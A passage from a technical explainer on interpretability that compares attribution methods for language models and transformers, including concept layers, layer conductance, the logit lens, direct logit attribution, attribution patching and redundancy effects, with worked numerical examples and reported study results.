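Here $\Delta\ell$ is the actual change, and $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ is the change predicted from the scores alone, without running the model on the altered input. Validity requires that training prepared the model for this kind of intervention. Gradients generally fail on agreement, and deletion methods generally fail on validity.

Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to meet both conditions. It is a masked diffusion model, which learns by restoring tokens hidden behind a special mask token, whereas most language models learn by predicting the next token. Steerling-8B therefore learns to treat a masked position as containing no information. One scores a token by replacing it with the mask and measuring the drop in the logit. This is leave-one-out with a baseline that was part of the model's training.

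The model also has a concept layer between the transformer and the unembedding matrix. The layer represents more than 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections" or "gradient descent", and writes the logit of a token $y$ as a sum:

$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

The term $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the remainder that the concepts don't account for. Suppose the logit for "goal" is 5, of which "football" contributes 3, "planning" 0.5 and the remainder 1.5. Because this layer only adds contributions, setting "football" to zero lowers the logit by exactly 3, which matches its attributed contribution, so $\xi=0$.

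A sum like this would be useless if the concepts had no clear meaning or if the remainder accounted for all of the output. Madsen and colleagues therefore also require that each concept's description be accurate and that the concepts account for a large enough share of the output. An automated system labeled over a trillion tokens of training text with concepts, and extra penalties during training encourage the model to use them. A concept labeled "sports" might still carry information about gender as well, in which case its contribution to the logit would be numerically correct but its label would be misleading.

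Guide Labs reports that adding the concept layer, which accounts for 4% of the parameters, made its models slightly less efficient. This loss didn't grow with scale across training runs that spanned a thousandfold range of computing power. Steerling-8B trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That gap reflects both the concept layer and the smaller amount of computing power used in training. Labeling the training text requires additional resources.

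Madsen and colleagues write that their guarantee covers particular questions about attribution and is "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". They also say that inherent interpretability doesn't mean total mechanistic transparency.

Masked training is a good answer to the objection about unfamiliar inputs, at least for models that have it. Steerling-8B learned to respond to masked words, so a drop in the logit when a word is masked is better evidence about that word. The solution doesn't carry over to existing next-token models such as Llama, or to the ones Guide Labs trained with a concept layer, because next-token models don't normally learn what a missing token means.

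Masking does not solve redundancy, which can occur even in a model fully accustomed to masks. In the toy example, removing either adjective alone lowers the probability by 0.05, so adding the scores predicts a drop of 0.10 when both are removed, but the actual drop is 0.40. Each score is the effect of masking one word, so agreement on single words is trivial, and experiments are needed to test whether the scores predict the effect of masking several.

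The concept layer's exactness is also limited to the layer itself. The attribution shows exactly how "football" affected the logit once the layer had registered that concept, but not how the rest of the network, which holds the other 96% of the parameters, turned the prompt into "football". Within the layer, the parameters are more transparent because each concept has a fixed vector of weights with a written description, and the sum shows which of these vectors contributed to a given output.

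## What a score at an early or a late layer measures

An attribution can start at any layer of a network, not only at a concept layer like Steerling-8B's. A researcher might want to know at what depth a model's prediction settles on "has" rather than "have", or how much layer 10 contributed to that prediction. Researchers answer such questions with several quantities that often have similar names but can give very different numbers for the same layer.

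### Cutting the network in two

Layer attribution splits the network at a chosen layer $l$. The lower part turns the input $x$ into activations $h$, usually the residual stream at every position, and the upper part $g$ turns these into the logit:

$$f(x)=g(h),\qquad h=h_l(x)$$

The method then treats $h$ as the input and applies one of the usual formulas to $g$. Integrated gradients, for instance, follow the straight line from baseline activations $h'$ to $h$. Each position still has its own vector, so one can add up the scores over that vector's entries, as with token embeddings. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), an early paper on measuring influence from inside a network, calls the place where the network is cut a slice.

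The function $g$ contains only the weights after the cut. With a fixed baseline such as zeros, the weights before the cut affect the scores only through the activations they produce. If two models share their upper layers and their lower layers produce the same activations for a sentence, their scores are identical, however different the lower weights are. The later the cut, the fewer weights the scores reflect. After the last layer, only the final normalization and the unembedding matrix remain in $g$.

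Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, tried cuts at several layers in models that rate how similar two sentences are. Late cuts needed fewer integration steps. In one model, a cut at layer 9 needed 50 steps to bring the error down to about 0.005, while a cut at layer 7 needed 1,000 to reach 0.002. The scores for earlier layers had not begun to converge after 2,500 steps, though in a second model of the same depth they had begun to by then. The late scores were also less informative. At layer 11, 38% of the scores for pairs of tokens were negative, but at the output vectors 95% were positive. In one example, the word "poorly" counted against the similarity of two sentences, but the scores at the output vectors did not show this.

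### Layer conductance

Layer conductance also scores the activations at a layer, but it takes the lower weights into account. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined it by running integrated gradients from the input as usual and counting how much of the attribution flows through each neuron. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this equals integrated gradients at the hidden layer along a particular, usually curved path:

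$$\text{Cond}_k=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{dh_k}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The path consists of the activations that the lower layers actually produce as the input moves in a straight line from its baseline.

Suppose a network has one input, $x=1$, with a baseline of 0. Its lower part computes $h_1=x$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$, and its upper part multiplies the two. Both activations are 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so layer attribution along a straight line gives each of them 0.5. In the network, however, $h_2$ stays at zero until $x$ reaches 0.5. Conductance takes this into account:

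$$\text{Cond}_1=\int_{0.5}^{1}(2x-1)\,dx=0.25,\qquad \text{Cond}_2=\int_{0.5}^{1}x\cdot 2\,dx=0.75$$

If the lower part computed $h_2=x$ instead, the activations at the input and the layer attributions would be the same, but both conductances would be 0.5.

Dhamdhere and colleagues checked conductance on 100 photos by switching off filters, which are groups of neurons in an image classifier. Conductance correlated with the resulting drop in the output at 0.79, compared with 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.07 for the activation alone. They argue that switching off one filter at a time favors gradient times activation.

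### Why a late position no longer stands for one word

The mixing that complicates attention in later layers also affects layer attribution, so a score for position 2 at layer 10 is not simply a score for the word "report". Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT-base, which has 12 layers. They calculated how sensitive the vector $e_j^l$ at position $j$ and layer $l$ is to each input embedding $x_i$, and expressed the result as a share:

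$$c_{i,j}^{l}=\frac{\big\|\partial e_j^{l}/\partial x_i\big\|}{\sum_k\big\|\partial e_j^{l}/\partial x_k\big\|}$$

If the sensitivities of the vector at "report" to the five words of the example were 1, 3, 2, 1 and 3, "report" would have a 30% share of its own vector.

Across about 21,700 tokens, the median contribution of a token to its own vector was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the first three layers, every token was the largest single contributor to its own vector. By the sixth layer, 18% of tokens were not, and in the last two layers, 30% were not.

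A late vector can consist mostly of context and still contain a readable trace of its own word. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn last-layer vectors back into input embeddings, and the nearest embedding was the right one 93% of the time. The candidates were only the tokens in the same input, 58 on average, so this is easier than recovering a word from the whole vocabulary. An attribution to a late vector doesn't distinguish the word's own trace from the context mixed into it. If position 2 gets a high score at layer 10, the model may be using the word "report", or something that layer 7 copied there from elsewhere.

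The shares measure only sensitivity to tiny changes, and they have no sign. They also come from BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words, a task that favors keeping track of what is at each position. A left-to-right model has to use the vector at each position to predict the next word, so its shares may differ.

### Attention and MLP within a layer

Brunner and colleagues' Hidden Token Attribution measures the combined effect of everything up to a given layer. LIG, published by Suzuki and colleagues in June 2026, covers a single layer and separates the attention block from the MLP. It applies integrated gradients twice, from the layer's input vectors to each head's output, and from the heads' outputs to the layer's output vector. Integrated gradients can only be applied to a single number, so LIG uses the distance between the output vector and its value at the baseline. It scales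 each set of scores to sum to 1, multiplies the scores along each path, and adds the products over the heads. For example, if "report" supplies 60% of one head's output and 10% of another's, and the two heads contribute equally to the layer's output, then "report" gets $0.6\times0.5+0.1\times0.5=35\%$.

Suzuki and colleagues compared these combined scores with integrated gradients applied to the whole layer at once, using BERT-base and 1,700 sentences. The two sets of scores were closest, at an average distance of 0.214, when both used the target token's own vector as the baseline for every token. With a baseline of zeros for the whole layer, the smallest distance was 0.769. The researchers caution against comparing these two numbers, since the reference changes along with the baseline. The distance of 0.214 is also low because the target token's vector is identical to the baseline, so its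 contribution to itself is zero in both calculations. When they estimated this missing contribution and included it in both, the distance was 0.784. The choice of baseline for the MLP hardly mattered.

In one plotted sentence, contributions came mainly from neighboring words near the input, from related but distant words around layer 4, and from the whole sentence in layers 9 to 11, but this pattern was not quantified. LIG also doesn't involve a logit, so it describes how information moves from one layer to the next, whether or not the model uses that information for its prediction.

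### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The logit lens turns the residual stream after layer $l$ into a prediction by skipping the remaining layers and applying the final normalization and the unembedding matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a twelve-layer model given the sequence A B C A B. The correct next token, C, might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and rise to first place by the last layer.

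These readings assume that an intermediate layer already stores information in the format that the unembedding matrix expects, which may be false. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) applied the logit lens to GPT-Neo-2.7B on one passage of text and found no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The paper's tuned lens, which first passes each layer's activations through a small translator trained for that layer, produced sensible predictions at much earlier layers. So an early layer that seems unreadable may just store its information in a different format. The survey also stresses that the logit lens is correlational, since it doesn't show whether later layers use the information it finds.

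A logit-lens reading includes everything written to the stream so far. Direct logit attribution instead scores one block, head or neuron. If $o_c$ is the vector that part $c$ adds to the stream at the last position, and $u_w$ is the column of $W_U$ for token $w$, its score is

$$\mathrm{DLA}_c(w)=\frac{o_c\cdot u_w}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the divisor in the final normalization (with the learned scale folded into $u_w$). Since the stream is a sum, the scores of all the parts and the original embedding add up to the logit, apart from bias terms. To explain "has" rather than "have", one can subtract the scores for the two words, as Ferrando and colleagues describe.

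Like LRP, the formula holds $\sigma$ fixed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that the scores for attention heads in a GPT-2 model missed their true direct effects by about 49% of the average effect, and that the error disappeared in a version of the model without normalization. But when *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) repeated its readings of individual neurons by intervening on the direct path to the output, the results differed only in size. For newer models such as Qwen3 and Gemma-3, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a version of the score without the normalization factor and calls it an approximation. Direct logit attribution is probably more reliable for ranking a model's parts than for measuring the size of their effects.

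#### IG-Lens

Logits add up across layers, but probabilities don't, because of the softmax. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, set out to divide a token's probability among the layers. The method draws a path through the model's successive residual streams, applies integrated gradients to each stretch, and credits the result to the layer where the stretch ends. By completeness, IG-Lens's default score is just the change in probability along the stretch:

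$$\phi_l=p_l-p_{l-1}$$

where $p_l$ is the logit-lens probability at layer $l$ and $l-1$ stands for the previous layer that the user selected. Anyone who has the logit-lens probabilities can get these scores by subtraction, without computing a gradient. Only the first score needs something extra, a baseline, for which Nguyen uses an average of the residual stream over the text. The scores add up exactly to the total change in probability, but they inherit the logit lens's problem with early layers.

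Nguyen's example is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answering a question with "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The tokenizer splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi".

| Token | Up to layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| "H" | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.984 |
| "anoi" | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 | 1.000 |

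The word "capital", which is repeated from the question, is readable by layer 12, while both pieces of the city's name become readable only in the last layers. Layer 12 was the earliest layer selected, so its score covers everything the first twelve layers did, and "capital" may have become readable well before then.

The last two layers may retrieve the name of the city, or an earlier layer may have already retrieved it in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode. Nguyen proposes disrupting each layer to test whether the probability falls most at the one where IG-Lens places the prediction. The paper describes this test as a plan and reports no results.

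Dhamdhere and colleagues showed that the conductances within any single layer sum to the total change in the prediction. Nguyen also objects that conductances don't sum to this total, but that is true only if one adds up the conductances of several layers. In a twelve-layer model, the sum over all layers is twelve times the total change.

### Direct and total effects

A network whose stream is a single number shows how far apart these quantities can be. The stream starts at 1. Layer 1 adds 2 regardless of its input, which brings the stream to 3. Layer 2 subtracts half of its input, so the output is 1.5.

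The direct effect of layer 1 is what its own addition contributes to the output if everything else stays the same. This is 2, the same as its direct logit attribution. The total effect is the change in the output from removing layer 1 and letting the rest of the network respond. Without layer 1, layer 2 receives 1 and subtracts 0.5, so the output falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the total effect is 1. The total effect minus the direct effect is the indirect effect, which is $-1$ because the presence of layer 1 causes layer 2 to subtract 1 more than it otherwise would.

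| Quantity | Value | Layers that affect it, given the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens after layer 1 | 3 | none |
| Direct effect of layer 1 | 2 | none |
| Layer attribution to the stream after layer 1, zero baseline | 1.5 | layer 2 |
| Total effect of layer 1 | 1 | layer 2 |
| Conductance of the stream after layer 1, starting value 0 as baseline | 0.5 | layers 1 and 2 |

Conductance is lowest because layer 1 adds 2 even at the baseline, where the output is 1. Conductance therefore measures only the rise in output from 1 to 1.5.

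The direct effect of 2 is correct, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what happens without layer 1. Nguyen mistakenly recommends direct logit attribution to readers who want a layer's total effect. To measure a total effect, researchers replace the layer's output and run the rest of the model again. This takes one run per part, so they often estimate the effect from gradients instead, which is called attribution patching. In this example, the slope of the output with respect to layer 1's addition is 0.5, so the estimate is $2\times0.5=1$, which is exactly the total effect.

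### When later layers compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect, measured as the drop in the logit of the model's preferred answer, was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One might expect the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of information they need.

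Two mechanisms were responsible. In the first, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, late MLP blocks tended to lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that had promoted the token was missing. Layer 2 in the small network works the same way. In the second, self-repair, the attention in layer 20 contributed more when the researchers disabled the attention in layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect. The small network would have this effect if an extra layer added 2 only when layer 1's contribution was missing. Layer 1 would then have a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of zero.

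Together, the two mechanisms restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest, compared with half at layer 2. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they affect the output through other layers. In very late layers, only the direct effects were sizeable, because little comes after them.

Some of the compensation happens without any learned backup. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that removing a part usually lowers the divisor in the next normalization, which amplifies everything left.

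*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found erasure in ordinary runs as well, which suggests that it is not just a reaction to damage that a model never experiences in use. The paper compared the vectors that different layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the vectors from neighboring layers pointed in partly opposite directions on average, with a cosine similarity of about $-0.2$. Vectors from layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Phi. OLMo 7B learned it during training, since it was missing 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%.

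Rescaling a layer's contribution before the next layer received it showed that the next layer responds to it. A larger contribution led to more opposition and a smaller one to less. The next layer also canceled some directions almost completely and strengthened others by about half. A direct logit attribution for a layer can therefore include content that the following layer removes, and a logit-lens reading can pick up a prediction that lasts for a single layer. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) had already demonstrated the first problem in a four-layer model, where later parts erased what an attention head in the first layer had written.

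Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer produces several possibilities and the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones. At the "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. They did not test this explanation.

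## How attributions from early and late layers compare

A score at a late layer reflects fewer of the model's weights than a score at the input, and it belongs to a position that no longer represents a single word. Still, several studies found that attributions at middle and late layers identify the important words better than attributions at the embeddings. Research on attention heads and MLP blocks has similarly found that gradients give too much credit to the early parts of a network. The evidence points to several causes for these results, some of which have little to do with depth, so distrusting early gradients may not resolve both problems.

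### Word scores from the middle of RoBERTa

*Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (Hou and Castanon, 2023) studied RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model similar to BERT, after fine-tuning it to classify text. The main method was Grad-CAM, which here multiplies each activation at a layer by its gradient, adds up the products at each position and replaces negative totals with zero. Each total belongs to one token at the embeddings but to a mixture of many tokens at layer 7, so Hou and Castanon needed a way to relate the later totals to words.

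Their solution resembles the logit lens. RoBERTa learned to fill in masked words during pretraining, so it has an output head that turns a last-layer vector into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Hou and Castanon applied this head to the vectors at an earlier layer and treated the probabilities as each token's share of the vector. If $s_j$ is the score of position $j$ and $P_{jt}$ is the probability of token $t$ there, the token's score is

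$$\phi_t=\sum_j P_{jt}\,s_j$$

Suppose the two positions of "gripping film" have scores of 2 and 1. The head gives "gripping" 70% and "film" 20% at the first position, and 30% and 60% at the second. Then "gripping" gets $0.7\times2+0.3\times1=1.7$ and "film" gets $0.2\times2+0.6\times1=1.0$. The method drops the remaining 0.3 of the total score of 3, which belongs to words that aren't in the text.

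This assumes that a head trained on last-layer vectors also works on vectors from middle layers. Hou and Castanon conjecture that it does, because all layers share the same vector space. The tuned lens results give a reason to doubt this, since they suggest that earlier layers may store information in a different format.

The scores were tested by masking tokens and drawing insertion and deletion curves for accuracy. The insertion curve is called the revealing test, and a larger area under it is better. The deletion curve is called the hiding test, and a smaller area is better. SST-2 consists of sentences from movie reviews, and AG News consists of news items on four topics.

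| | SST-2, revealing | SST-2, hiding | AG News, revealing | AG News, hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM at the embeddings | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Grad-CAM at layer 6 | 0.854 | 0.617 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Grad-CAM at layer 7 | 0.867 | 0.609 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM at layer 8 | 0.836 | 0.660 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.804 | 0.756 | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Shapley values | – | – | 0.905 | 0.567 |
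| Random scores | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |

On SST-2, layer 7 did clearly better than the embeddings on both tests. The integrated gradients for SST-2 come from a larger RoBERTa, so that row isn't a fair comparison. On AG News, Shapley values scored best on both tests, by a wide margin on the hiding test. They start from the input and involve every layer, so including the early layers evidently doesn't rule out a good explanation. They took far more computation than Grad-CAM, which needs a single backward pass, because the software added the tokens one at a time in 25 random orders.

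The advantage of the middle layers is also less certain than it appears in the table. Only the scores from later layers went through the output head, so the comparison with the embeddings changes both the layer and the use of the output head. Hou and Castanon also reported the layers that did best on these same tests. When they used plain gradients instead of Grad-CAM on AG News, the revealing score was 0.883 at the embeddings and 0.891 at layer 6, but 0.866 at layer 5 and 0.847 at layer 7. Picking a layer next to the best one would therefore have given a worse result than using the embeddings.

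Hou and Castanon's explanation is that early layers mostly handle word order and syntax, while later layers hold the information that matters for the task. In support, they listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each class in SST-2. With integrated gradients, "dumb", "stupid" and "tedious" were on both the positive and the negative list, while with layer 7 the lists had no token in common. This comparison is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness, because a model could use the same word as evidence for different classes in different sentences.

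An older experiment on BERT complicates this explanation. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, replaced part of a layer's output $X$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$T=\mu\odot X+(1-\mu)\odot\epsilon$$

For each text, the bottleneck method adjusts $\mu$ to let through as little information as possible while preserving the right prediction. A token's score is the amount of information that still gets through at its position. With the noise after layer 9, removing the top 11% of tokens from IMDB movie reviews lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.229, compared with 0.090 for integrated gradients. On AG News, the bottleneck did slightly worse (0.029, compared with 0.036 for integrated gradients).

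Jiang and colleagues then tried every layer on 1,000 IMDB reviews and found that layers 1, 8 and 9 worked best. They suggest that the vectors at layer 1 are still distinct enough to show each word's sentiment, and they note that BERT can stop at layer 8 or 9 and still classify nearly as well. So the first layer contains usable information about which words matter, even if a gradient taken there doesn't reveal it well.

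### Combining maps from several layers

Choosing the best layer for every model and task is inconvenient, and one alternative is to combine several. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, did this for vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. They ran an attribution method from each layer in turn and added up the resulting maps. A variant, SkipPLUS, leaves out the first half of the layers:

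$$\text{SkipPLUS}(x)=\sum_{l=m}^{L-1}A(f_l,x_l),\qquad m=\lceil L/2\rceil$$

Here $A$ is any attribution method, $x_l$ is the input to layer $l$, and $f_l$ is the part of the network from that layer onward. Layers are numbered from zero, so for a 12-layer model the sum covers layers 6 to 11.

Mehri and colleagues' main example was DecompX, which splits each vector into one part per token and passes the parts forward through the network. Its attribution maps were noisy when it started at the first layers and much cleaner when it started later, a change they call SkipPLUS. They tested three models, using 5,000 photos for two of them and 2,000 bone X-rays for the third. In the removal tests, they took patches out of the input completely rather than painting over them. DecompX with SkipPLUS did best on nearly every measure, except when patches were restored to the largest model, where it was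 only competitive.

This supports the view that early layers add noise, with two qualifications. First, Mehri and colleagues also dropped the layers one by one and found two good starting points, the middle layer and the very first, so keeping all the layers worked fairly well too. Second, some of the gains for other methods came from adding maps, whereas attention rollout multiplies them. A long product of small numbers can shrink to almost zero, and on a standard vision transformer this left one rollout-based method with nearly empty maps that scored worse than random ones.

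Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, designed CA-LIG mainly for encoder models such as BERT. It applies integrated gradients to the input of each layer to score each position, multiplies these scores by the gradient of the output with respect to the attention fractions, and averages over the heads. It then normalizes each layer's matrix and multiplies the matrices from all layers together, as attention rollout does.

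On an image model, CA-LIG scored 0.617 for insertion and 0.215 for deletion. The best competitor, a version of LRP that also uses attention gradients, scored 0.567 and 0.237. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.473 and 0.346. This comparison doesn't show whether combining layers caused the improvement, since CA-LIG also adds attention gradients and the table has no single-layer version. For text, the quantitative test measured overlap with words that people had marked as important, so it again tested plausibility. Because of the normalization, the final scores needn't add up to the logit, although completeness was a reason for starting from integrated gradients.

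Mersha and Kalita also plotted how their scores change with depth in a BERT classifier for one sentence, "This movie was absolutely amazing". The scores stayed low in the first layers, peaked at layer 8, dipped at layer 10 and were highest at layer 12, where they concentrated on "absolutely" and "amazing". Because the plot covers only one sentence, it illustrates the method but doesn't establish a pattern. Producing such a plot also takes a lot of computation, about 600 forward and backward passes for 12 layers and the 50 integration steps they used.

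### Changing the backward rules layer by layer

The experiments so far stopped the attribution at a layer. You et al. instead carried every attribution back to the input tokens and changed how relevance passes through particular layers on the way. They used two BERT-base classifiers, one for SST (sentences from movie reviews) and one for full IMDB reviews. In some layers they used the AttnLRP rules, which send part of the relevance through the attention fractions, and in others the CP-LRP rules, which hold the fractions fixed. They then measured how well the token scores correlated with leave-one-out.

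| Layers with attention held fixed | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On SST, most of the gain comes from the upper half of the network. Fixing attention in layers 7 to 12 did slightly better than fixing it everywhere, and layer 10 was the most useful single layer. You et al. observed that attention is flatter in several middle and late layers, and they expect the linear approximation of the softmax to fail where attention is flat.

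The IMDB results don't follow this pattern. Fixing attention in every layer hardly changed the correlation, and fixing attention in only the last two layers lowered it. The highest correlation, 0.30, came from fixing attention in the first seven, eight or nine layers. You et al. suggest that the words in longer reviews are more correlated with each other, which makes leave-one-out harder to match.

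Leave-one-out may also be a poor standard for long reviews, because they often express the same opinion in many words and leave-one-out handles such redundancy badly. You et al. compared removing the least relevant text first with removing the most relevant first, where a larger gap between the two results is better. On IMDB, the gap was 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP, but only 3.14 for leave-one-out. On SST, AttnLRP had a slightly larger gap than CP-LRP (0.83 against 0.79), even though it agreed much less with leave-one-out.

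On SST, the scores at the embeddings improved a lot when You and colleagues changed only the rules for layers 7 to 12. A bad score at the input can therefore result from an approximation much nearer the output, and doesn't have to reflect anything about the early layers.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching can show which heads and MLP blocks matter. It runs the model on one prompt, such as "A report about the Impressionists", while replacing one part's activation with its value from a similar prompt, such as "Some reports about the Impressionists". If the model's preference for "has" over "have" mostly disappears, that part was probably carrying the information that the subject is singular. The change in output is the part's total effect.

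Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each position as separate, and each would need its own run. A shortcut that Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced estimates all of these effects at once. If part $n$ has activation $n(x)$ on the original prompt and $n(x')$ on the altered one, the estimated change in the output $y$ is

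$$\hat I(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial n}$$

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. Apart from the sign, this is gradient times input with a realistic baseline in place of zero. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies every gradient.

Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which attribution patching misses important parts. One is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the first has a score 6 higher than the second. The first token then gets 99.75% of the attention, and the slope of that attention with respect to the score is only 0.0025. If patching a key removes the difference in scores, attention to the first token falls to 50%, but the straight-line estimate gives a fall of about 1.5 percentage points, which is too small by a factor of more than 30. To correct this, they recalculate the attention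 fractions with the patched key or query and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Correcting all keys and queries together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other situation is cancellation. Suppose a part has a direct effect of 2 on the logit, and later layers contribute $-1.8$ in response, so its total effect is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates that response by just 10%, the estimated total is $2-1.98=0.02$, a tenth of the true value. Such cancellation is common because late MLP blocks often counteract what earlier layers wrote. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer disturbs the cancellation, so a part that affects the output through several routes is less likely to receive an estimate near zero.

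AtP\* is the version with both corrections. In tests on models up to the size of Pythia-12B, plain attribution patching found the important parts with less compute than the other approximations, and AtP\* missed fewer of them. Kramár and colleagues still recommend checking the highest-ranked parts by actually patching them. Neither failure is specific to a particular depth, since attention can saturate in any layer and cancellation only requires later components.

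Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the error more generally to how the rest of the network responds. If $\delta$ is the change in a part's activation, the true effect is

$$\Delta=\nabla y\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta+\text{smaller terms}$$

The first term is attribution patching. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives, so the second term describes how the slope changes as the activation moves. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation ($r=0.04$) between this curvature and that of the patched neuron's own activation function. A correction based only on the neuron therefore can't predict the error.

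Calculating the second term takes one more backward pass. For Llama-3.1-8B on a task that requires ending a sentence with the right person's name, the correction reduced the error on the five most important parts from 19.8% to 8.4%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 3.5%. The method helped much less on factual prompts, and for Gemma-2-9B the error fell only from 60.8% to about 57%.

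Zhang and Wang also found that their estimate of the relative error in the 24-layer Pythia-410M was highest around layers 11 to 15, not in the earliest layers. In GPT-2, the most notable failure involved an early head, in the fifth of 12 layers, that detects repeated words. Activation patching ranked it 7th, but attribution patching, a gradient method, ranked it 27th and underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction raised it to 12th.

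### Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reported the opposite pattern. Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on longer lists. Each model had four layers, each with four heads and an MLP. Ye ranked these 20 parts by gradient and by how much accuracy fell when a part's output was replaced with its average. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 over nine training runs on reversal and 0.27 over ten runs on sorting, one of which had a negative correlation.

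Ye called a part a Gradient Bloat if its gradient rank was at least six places too high, and a Hidden Hero if it was at least six places too low. For sorting, the heads in the ten runs were distributed as follows, with the layers numbered from 1:

| Layer | Average gradient | Gradient Bloats | Hidden Heroes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.139 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.172 | 21 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.093 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0 | 17 |

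Gradients therefore overrated many heads in the second layer and underrated many in the last. Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. A head near the top of the gradient ranking can't be much underrated, and the reverse holds near the bottom. When gradients are largest in layer 2 and smallest in layer 4, a weak match between the gradient and accuracy rankings will put most Bloats in layer 2 and most Heroes in layer 4.

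These gradients also differ from the ones in attribution patching. Ye measured the size of the loss gradient with respect to each part's value and output weights, which shows how sensitive the model is to a change in those weights but not how much the part contributed. Researchers often use gradients of this kind to decide which parts of a network to prune, or remove, to make it smaller.

Ye attributes the mismatch mainly to redundancy. A simplified model shows how this works. Suppose the score for the right answer exceeds the score for the wrong one by

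$$m=h_1+h_2+h_3+h_4-4$$

Three early heads each contribute 1 and do the same job, and a late head contributes $h_4=3$, so $m=2$ and the answer is right. The gradient of the usual training loss is the same for every head, about 0.12 in size. Removing one early head leaves $m=1$, so the answer is still right, but removing the late head gives $m=-1$, which is wrong. Judged by removing one head at a time, the gradient overstates the importance of each early head and understates that of the late head. But removing all three early heads also gives $m=-1$, so as a group they are as necessary as the late head.

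Multiplying each gradient by the head's contribution would give the late head three times the score of each early one. Attribution patching with a baseline of zero would therefore rank these heads correctly, which is a reason not to apply Ye's result directly to that method. The example also depends on measuring accuracy. Removing one early head reduces the margin from 2 to 1, but the final answer is still right, so accuracy doesn't change.

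Ye's sorting experiments show the same contrast between removing one part and removing a group. Removing a single Bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. The ten runs had 35 Bloats among their heads, or three to four per run, so the individual drops add up to about 11 points per run. Ye describes the joint drop as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares it with the average drop for one Bloat rather than with the sum. If the joint test removed all of a model's Bloats, the drop was about four times the sum, which is still strong evidence of redundancy.

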